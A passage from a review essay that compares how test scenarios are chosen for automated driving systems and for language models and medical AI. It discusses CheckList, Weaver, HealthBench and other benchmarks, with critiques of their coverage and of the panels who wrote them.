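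This prevents many of the impossible movements that a language model or a careless search might produce. But the motion planner also looks for paths that avoid collisions, so other road users may drive more sensibly than real people do, unless the person writing the description asks for something dangerous.

Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, generate concrete scenarios from a drawing. In their example, an automated car with another car behind it approaches three parked vehicles, and a cyclist crosses the road from behind them. The engineer fixes the length of the road and the automated car's initial speed, and limits the speed of the car behind. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then calculates a path for every road user.

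Adding a condition that rules out the previous solution and running the solver again can produce more scenarios, but the next one could be almost identical, with the cyclist a few centimetres further along. Putze and colleagues therefore measure how much the paths in a collection differ and use the result to compare ways of running the solver. Their measures cover only movement, so a collection could score well for diversity even if every scenario took place in dry weather with the same cyclist.

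| Design | What people choose | What software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Birkemeyer and Schaefer | The features and the ranges of their values | Combinations of features and exact values |
| Liu and colleagues | The skills, the parameters and the pass rule | Test values and dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles |
| Bartocci and colleagues | The order of events and limits on positions | A plan and paths that carry it out |
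| Putze and colleagues | The road, the road users, the conditions and the order of events | Everyone's path |

In all four designs, people decide what can appear in a scenario. How much this matters may depend on the design domain. The engineer who said that experts soon stop adding coverage thought they might be enough for a system that operates in a confined area, where they can recognise most critical scenarios and plan a safe fallback for the rest. A specialist at another company disagreed, pointing out that loose wheels and other flying objects cause many accidents every year and that nobody could list every way this might happen, even for a small area.

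One large manufacturer in the interviews already does something like the missing comparison. Its engineers look for scenarios using experts, their own recordings, public reports and standards, then analyse what each source failed to provide. If the company published the counts, other teams could judge much better how much effort to put into each source.

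## Choosing what to test in language models and medical AI

People can ask a chatbot about anything, in any words. Its testers have no road and usually no operational design domain from which to draw up a list of situations, so they must decide for themselves which subjects, users and ways of asking to include. Researchers have built tools that help individual testers think more widely, and have hired panels of professionals, especially doctors, to write or choose the tests.

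### A grid of capabilities and test types

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a grid called CheckList for testing language software. The rows are ten capabilities, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events and robustness to typing errors. The columns are three types of test. For software that rates tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative, they work like this:

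- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the rating stays the same.
- A directional test changes something that should matter. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive.

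A tester asks what could go wrong in each cell, much as a HAZOP team applies guide words to a function. Templates then turn one idea into many examples, just as a logical scenario yields many concrete ones. If a tester lists ten alternatives each for the negation, the verb and the noun in "I didn't love the food", the template yields 1,000 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the grid with 18 people who had experience with language software. The participants had two hours, including instructions, to find faults in a model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Six worked without help, six had the list of capabilities, and six had the list and the templates.

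| Average per person | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which raised the number of bugs worth fixing from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7. People without the list tested little besides typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, while those with it together covered every capability.

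HAZOP still lacks a comparison like this one. The result probably overstates the list's benefit a little, because Ribeiro and colleagues had tested the same model and knew where it was weak. Only one participant had worked on the Quora task before, so the experiment also doesn't show how much a list helps someone who knows the system well.

The Microsoft team behind a commercial rating service already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and customers had been reporting faults for years. In a session of about five hours with the researchers, the team still thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of its ideas were ones the researchers had missed, such as testing hashtags with the words run together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). There was no comparison group, and the researchers helped to write the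 tests, but the session suggests that a grid can help even people who have tested a system for a long time think of new tests.

The grid also revealed failures that a sample of ordinary text had missed. One research model correctly judged 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard set of film reviews, but it failed on 85% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". These models are long obsolete, but testers who rely on recorded examples can still miss such failures, because a model can get most of the examples right for the wrong reasons.

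CheckList has been adapted many times. *AutoTestForge* (2025), which automates much of the work, lists versions for hate speech, clinical text and 12 languages. Its own tests cover fairness, robustness and taxonomy (synonyms and similar relations between words), which were all rows in CheckList's 2020 grid, so the automation adds more tests to existing rows.

### A map of related concepts

CheckList's rows are about language, so they don't tell a tester which subjects to try. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, built a tool called Weaver to help with that. It works as follows:

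1. The tester types in a seed concept, such as "online toxicity".
2. A language model answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what types there are, what causes it and how people do it. The answers become new concepts, and the software asks the same questions about those.
3. From the resulting map, the software recommends ten concepts to start with.
4. The tester picks concepts to test, asks for more around any of them, or adds new ones.

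In step 3, the software looks for the ten concepts with the highest value of

sum of the distances between them + α × sum of their relevance

where α sets the balance between variety and relevance. The distances come from a model that represents meanings as numbers. For relevance, another language model estimates how natural it sounds to say that the concept "often occurs in the context of" the seed. This favours common associations, so a rare but serious problem can rank low, although the tester may still reach it by exploring the map.

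Twenty graduate students used Weaver to test how ChatGPT judged whether a sentence was for or against feminism, or for or against fighting climate change. Each student tested one subject with the map and the other without it, and the researchers varied the order. A language model suggested test sentences in both cases. The students spent 25 minutes testing and then five minutes choosing concepts worth testing in future.

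The students identified 57.6% more concepts with the map. To check that these weren't just variations on the same few ideas, the researchers pooled the concepts from all 20 students and used software to group similar ones, which produced 41 groups for feminism and 46 for climate change. The students covered 47.7% more groups when they had the map. Without it, they increasingly returned to groups they had already covered, like the people in the Oklahoma experiments whose later ideas were mostly variations on earlier ones.

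The students found about 11 failures each, with or without the map. Yang and colleagues say this is because writing and checking test sentences took up most of the session, so a student with a longer list of concepts couldn't try many more of them. They expect that students with the map would find more failures in a longer session, which is reasonable but untested. Clicking a suggested concept is quicker than thinking of one and typing it in, so part of the 57.6% may reflect convenience.

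Two sets of failures could be equal in number but differ in variety. Eleven failures that all involve sarcasm are less useful than eleven from different subjects. About three quarters of the students agreed that the map helped them find more varied failures, but the study measured the variety of the concepts, not the variety of the failures.

The map also influenced which concepts students explored. When testing for feminism, students who used the map explored violence much more often than students without it, and rarely explored science and engineering careers, which students without it had often thought of. As with a scenario catalogue, testers should list their own concepts before opening the map.

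### What the map's 90.6% measures

Yang and colleagues also checked how complete the map was by comparing it with reference lists of concepts for four tasks. The map contained 90.6% of the listed concepts.

| Task | Source of the reference list | Concepts listed | Share found in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pedestrians in images | Existing documents | 146 | 91.8% |
| Detecting hateful memes | An earlier user study | 101 | 93.1% |
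| Judging views on feminism | Students in the Weaver study | 145 | 86.9% |
| Judging views on climate change | Students in the Weaver study | 185 | 91.4% |

For the last two tasks, the reference list contains the concepts that students, about ten per subject, thought of when they worked without the map. If none of them thought of a concept, leaving it out doesn't count against the map.

Suppose 300 concepts matter for feminism. The students named 145 of them, and the map contains 126 of those (86.9%). It could contain anywhere from none to all of the other 155, so its true coverage could be anywhere from 42% to 94%. The students and the language model probably find the same concepts easy to think of, for the same reasons that two similar teams of experts overlap. That would put the true coverage below 86.9%, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

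The two lists from outside the study are better evidence, and the results for them are slightly higher. They have a milder form of the same weakness, because documents and earlier participants also leave things out. Deciding when two phrases meant the same concept also took judgment, and two of the researchers agreed substantially but not perfectly. The 90.6% figure is for the whole map of around 500 concepts, while a tester starts with ten.

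The concepts missing from the map were either very specific, such as an old photo in a meme, or combinations of two ideas that the map contained separately, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. A map like this would therefore be a better source of elements for driving scenarios than of complete scenarios.

### Setting the bounds

Choosing the seed also takes judgment. In one case study, a developer was testing a tool that explains computer code. The first seeds were about the difficulties of summarising code in general, and the suggestions were too generic to be useful. The suggestions improved once the developer narrowed the seed to the trouble novice programmers have with code for drawing charts. The developer had never stated the tool's purpose so precisely before, and the narrower seed was in effect a short operational design domain.

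Some language systems already have a domain defined in writing. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, has to follow the airline's policy, which a tester can go through item by item. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used two language models to check 50 hand-built airline tasks. The tasks scored only 0.31 to 0.46 for coverage of policy violations, so no task tested a substantial share of the policy's items. The task builders may have wanted realistic conversations more than full coverage, but the result suggests that even a written domain doesn't help much unless somebody checks the tests against it.

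In some generated tests, the answer that the software treated as correct included invented steps, skipped a confirmation the policy required, or otherwise broke the policy. A tester who relied on these answers could have failed an agent for following the policy.

A newer approach has experts check generated tests for realism. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), staff at an organisation rate test cases from 1 to 5 on whether they or their colleagues would meet such a situation at work and would share it with an AI system. The second condition matters because a situation can be common in an office and still never reach the chatbot if nobody would type the confidential details into it. But people may be poor judges of what their colleagues type, and rating existing cases won't reveal missing ones.

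### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 conversations about health for testing language models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians in 26 specialties took part, with experience of practising in 60 countries. That is a far larger panel than any in the driving studies. Physicians decided what to test at the beginning of the process, and how to score it at the end:

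1. Physicians listed scenarios that the tests should cover.
2. A language model wrote most of the conversations from those scenarios. Others came from people who tried to make models fail, or started from search queries.
3. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and favoured difficult ones.
4. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each conversation, 48,562 in all.

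HealthBench has seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. Most concern how a model should respond rather than which illnesses it should know about. A test set can therefore cover all seven themes and contain almost nothing on a common disease. About 3,700 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions came from consumers, and an analysis of those found only three that were mainly about heart failure.

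In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple compared HealthBench with five other health test sets. A language model labelled the questions in HealthBench and three of the others, and a program with fixed rules labelled the remaining two, which are based on fitness tracker data. Two physicians checked a sample of the language model's labels for HealthBench and judged about 97% of them reasonable. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that the six sets together neglect children and older people, chronic disease, prevention, medical documents and mental health crises.

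Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. In HealthBench, 8% of consumer questions were about managing a chronic condition, while chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. But people may not ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor for. One of the other five sets contains real posts from online forums where people put questions to physicians, and only 11% of those were about managing a condition. Most of the difference between HealthBench and doctors' visits therefore seems to come from what people ask online rather than from the panel's omissions. It is also uncertain how many of HealthBench's questions concerned older people. Only 1.9% were clearly about someone over 65, but 88% came from adults who didn't give their age.

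The forum posts are a fairer comparison for the other criticisms. These figures come from the counts that Rajkomar and colleagues published:

| | HealthBench, consumer questions | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 16 words | 150 words |
| Mention medication | 7.0% | 40.2% |
| Include laboratory results | 2.2% | 17.7% |
| Concern the time after childbirth | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Mention suicidal thoughts | 0.2% | 1.2% |
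| High risk | 9.3% | 9.8% |

The share of high-risk questions is about right, but their content differs. HealthBench has more conversations about mental health after childbirth (79) than about anxiety (49) or depression (47). This is probably because a physician listed one such scenario and the language model wrote many conversations from it. That would make the benchmark look more varied than the list of scenarios it was written from.

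The 0.2% for suicidal thoughts amounts to nine conversations. A model that mishandled 28% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of getting all nine right. Matching the forum's share would raise the number only to about 45. Suicidal thoughts are serious enough that a test set should probably include many more of these conversations than their share of ordinary use would suggest. Rajkomar and colleagues say they haven't shown that models do badly in these situations, only that the tests provide very little evidence either way.

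However, people write at length when they expect one reply from a doctor, as in a forum post, and may give a chatbot the same details a few at a time. That could explain some of the difference in length, but this explanation is limited because about 59% of HealthBench's consumer conversations contain only one user message. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI had described the conversations as multi-turn.

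Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench from the point of view of African health care. They argue that its reliance on expert opinion could build in regional biases and individual doctors' habits, and that it has too little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose tying the scoring to published clinical guidelines instead. This would make the criteria easier to defend, but guidelines don't determine which patients appear in the tests.

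HealthBench covers malaria better, though malaria isn't usually classed as a neglected disease. It has 29 of the 39 malaria questions in the six sets, perhaps because global health was one of its themes. If so, naming a theme produces tests that wouldn't otherwise exist, much as adding a row to CheckList's grid does. But 29 questions are still few for a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

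### Cases from real practice

Doctors could write every case themselves, but this is expensive. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, physicians drew on real clinical practice and spent about 8 to 16 hours on each case, including the scoring criteria. That comes to roughly 29,600 hours, not counting the two to four hours per case that other physicians spent on review. This expense may explain why OpenAI had a model write most of HealthBench.

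Selecting scenarios from existing records takes less work than writing new ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, drew on 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist a question. Three physicians sampled them at random and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical significance, and the final test kept ten per specialty. These were questions that doctors had needed to ask, but requiring enough detail removes vague questions, which may be the kind that a model answers most dangerously.

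*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users unintentionally omit context, ask leading questions and keep returning to the same points on ambiguous problems such as mental health. A physician who invents a patient knows which facts matter and tends to include them, so the physician must deliberately leave out something important to imitate a real user.

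The difference between tidy tests and real requests is easier to measure in programming. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that users typed into coding software with 1,229 problem descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability. About 88% of the real requests contained little more than the problem, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the test descriptions were that bare. Most gave further details, such as the software version or the steps to reproduce the fault.

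*RealSWE* concludes that such tests probably overestimate how well models do in practice. This is plausible, though a real user can correct the software in the next message. The test descriptions resemble polished issue reports, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about cases a panel invents. If anything, an expert who writes a test from scratch has more reason to be clear, because a vague test is hard to mark.

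Test designers who use real conversations still have to choose which ones to include. *UXBench* (2026) draws 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 interactions with a Chinese chatbot, sampled at random so that they resemble ordinary use. Its first step removes conversations with sexual, violent or other harmful content. There are good ethical reasons for this filter, but it may also remove conversations with people in a crisis, a group HealthBench already has too few of. A later step drops cases with low quality scores, which may also remove some of the messiness of ordinary use.

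*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes combining real questions with very little editing, questions that experts write about situations users seldom raise, and synthetic questions that fill the rest of a grid of subjects, tasks and difficulty levels. About 65% of the questions stay the same from one round to the next to keep results comparable. The questions are secret so that companies can't tailor their models to them. This also means outsiders can't count what is missing, whereas Rajkomar and colleagues could do so with HealthBench.

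### Who the testers are

A panel's background affects what it chooses to test, but few studies have given people from different backgrounds the same language model and compared the problems they find. The Weaver experiment included students with more and less experience of language software, and both groups identified more concepts with the map. But all of them were graduate students with technical training, so they may have overlooked the same things.

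*ClinConsensus* has some of the best recent evidence, although it concerns how physicians mark answers rather than which cases they write. Two groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 language models against the same criteria, and each group made 82,500 decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The other had 45, all fully qualified and some senior.

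The two groups were about equally strict overall. The mostly junior group marked 51% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54%. But they disagreed on roughly one decision in four. Disagreement was often highest for answers that sounded plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take a drug. A tester who mentally fills in the missing warning sees no problem with an answer that another tester considers dangerously incomplete.

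Seniority may not explain the disagreement, since two groups of equally experienced doctors might have disagreed just as much, and the comparison didn't test this. The comparison still shows that the number of failures a test finds depends partly on who reads the answers, even when everyone uses the same cases and criteria.

Where the case writers work probably matters too. About 1,800 of the 2,500 cases in *ClinConsensus* came from 100 physicians at tertiary hospitals, the large hospitals that treat the most complicated patients. Their cases are likely to include more unusual cancers and fewer ordinary coughs than a village clinic would see. For *First, do NOHARM*, the three physicians who picked the candidates came from internal medicine, dermatology and neurology, so they had to judge what was clinically significant in specialties outside their own fields.

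Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily correct such biases. When clinicians adapted part of HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), one physician selected and edited scoring criteria drafted by a language model, and two others reviewed the result. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria. The first physician may have done the job well, but reviewers who see only an edited list are unlikely to notice what the editor removed or never considered.

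*Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, limits each expert to three questions so that no one person's interests dominate. This is an easy way to get variety, and a driving team could copy it for the first round of a scenario workshop. But the test's rules also require typical, frequent tasks instead of edge cases, so they exclude rare problems that only one specialist has seen.
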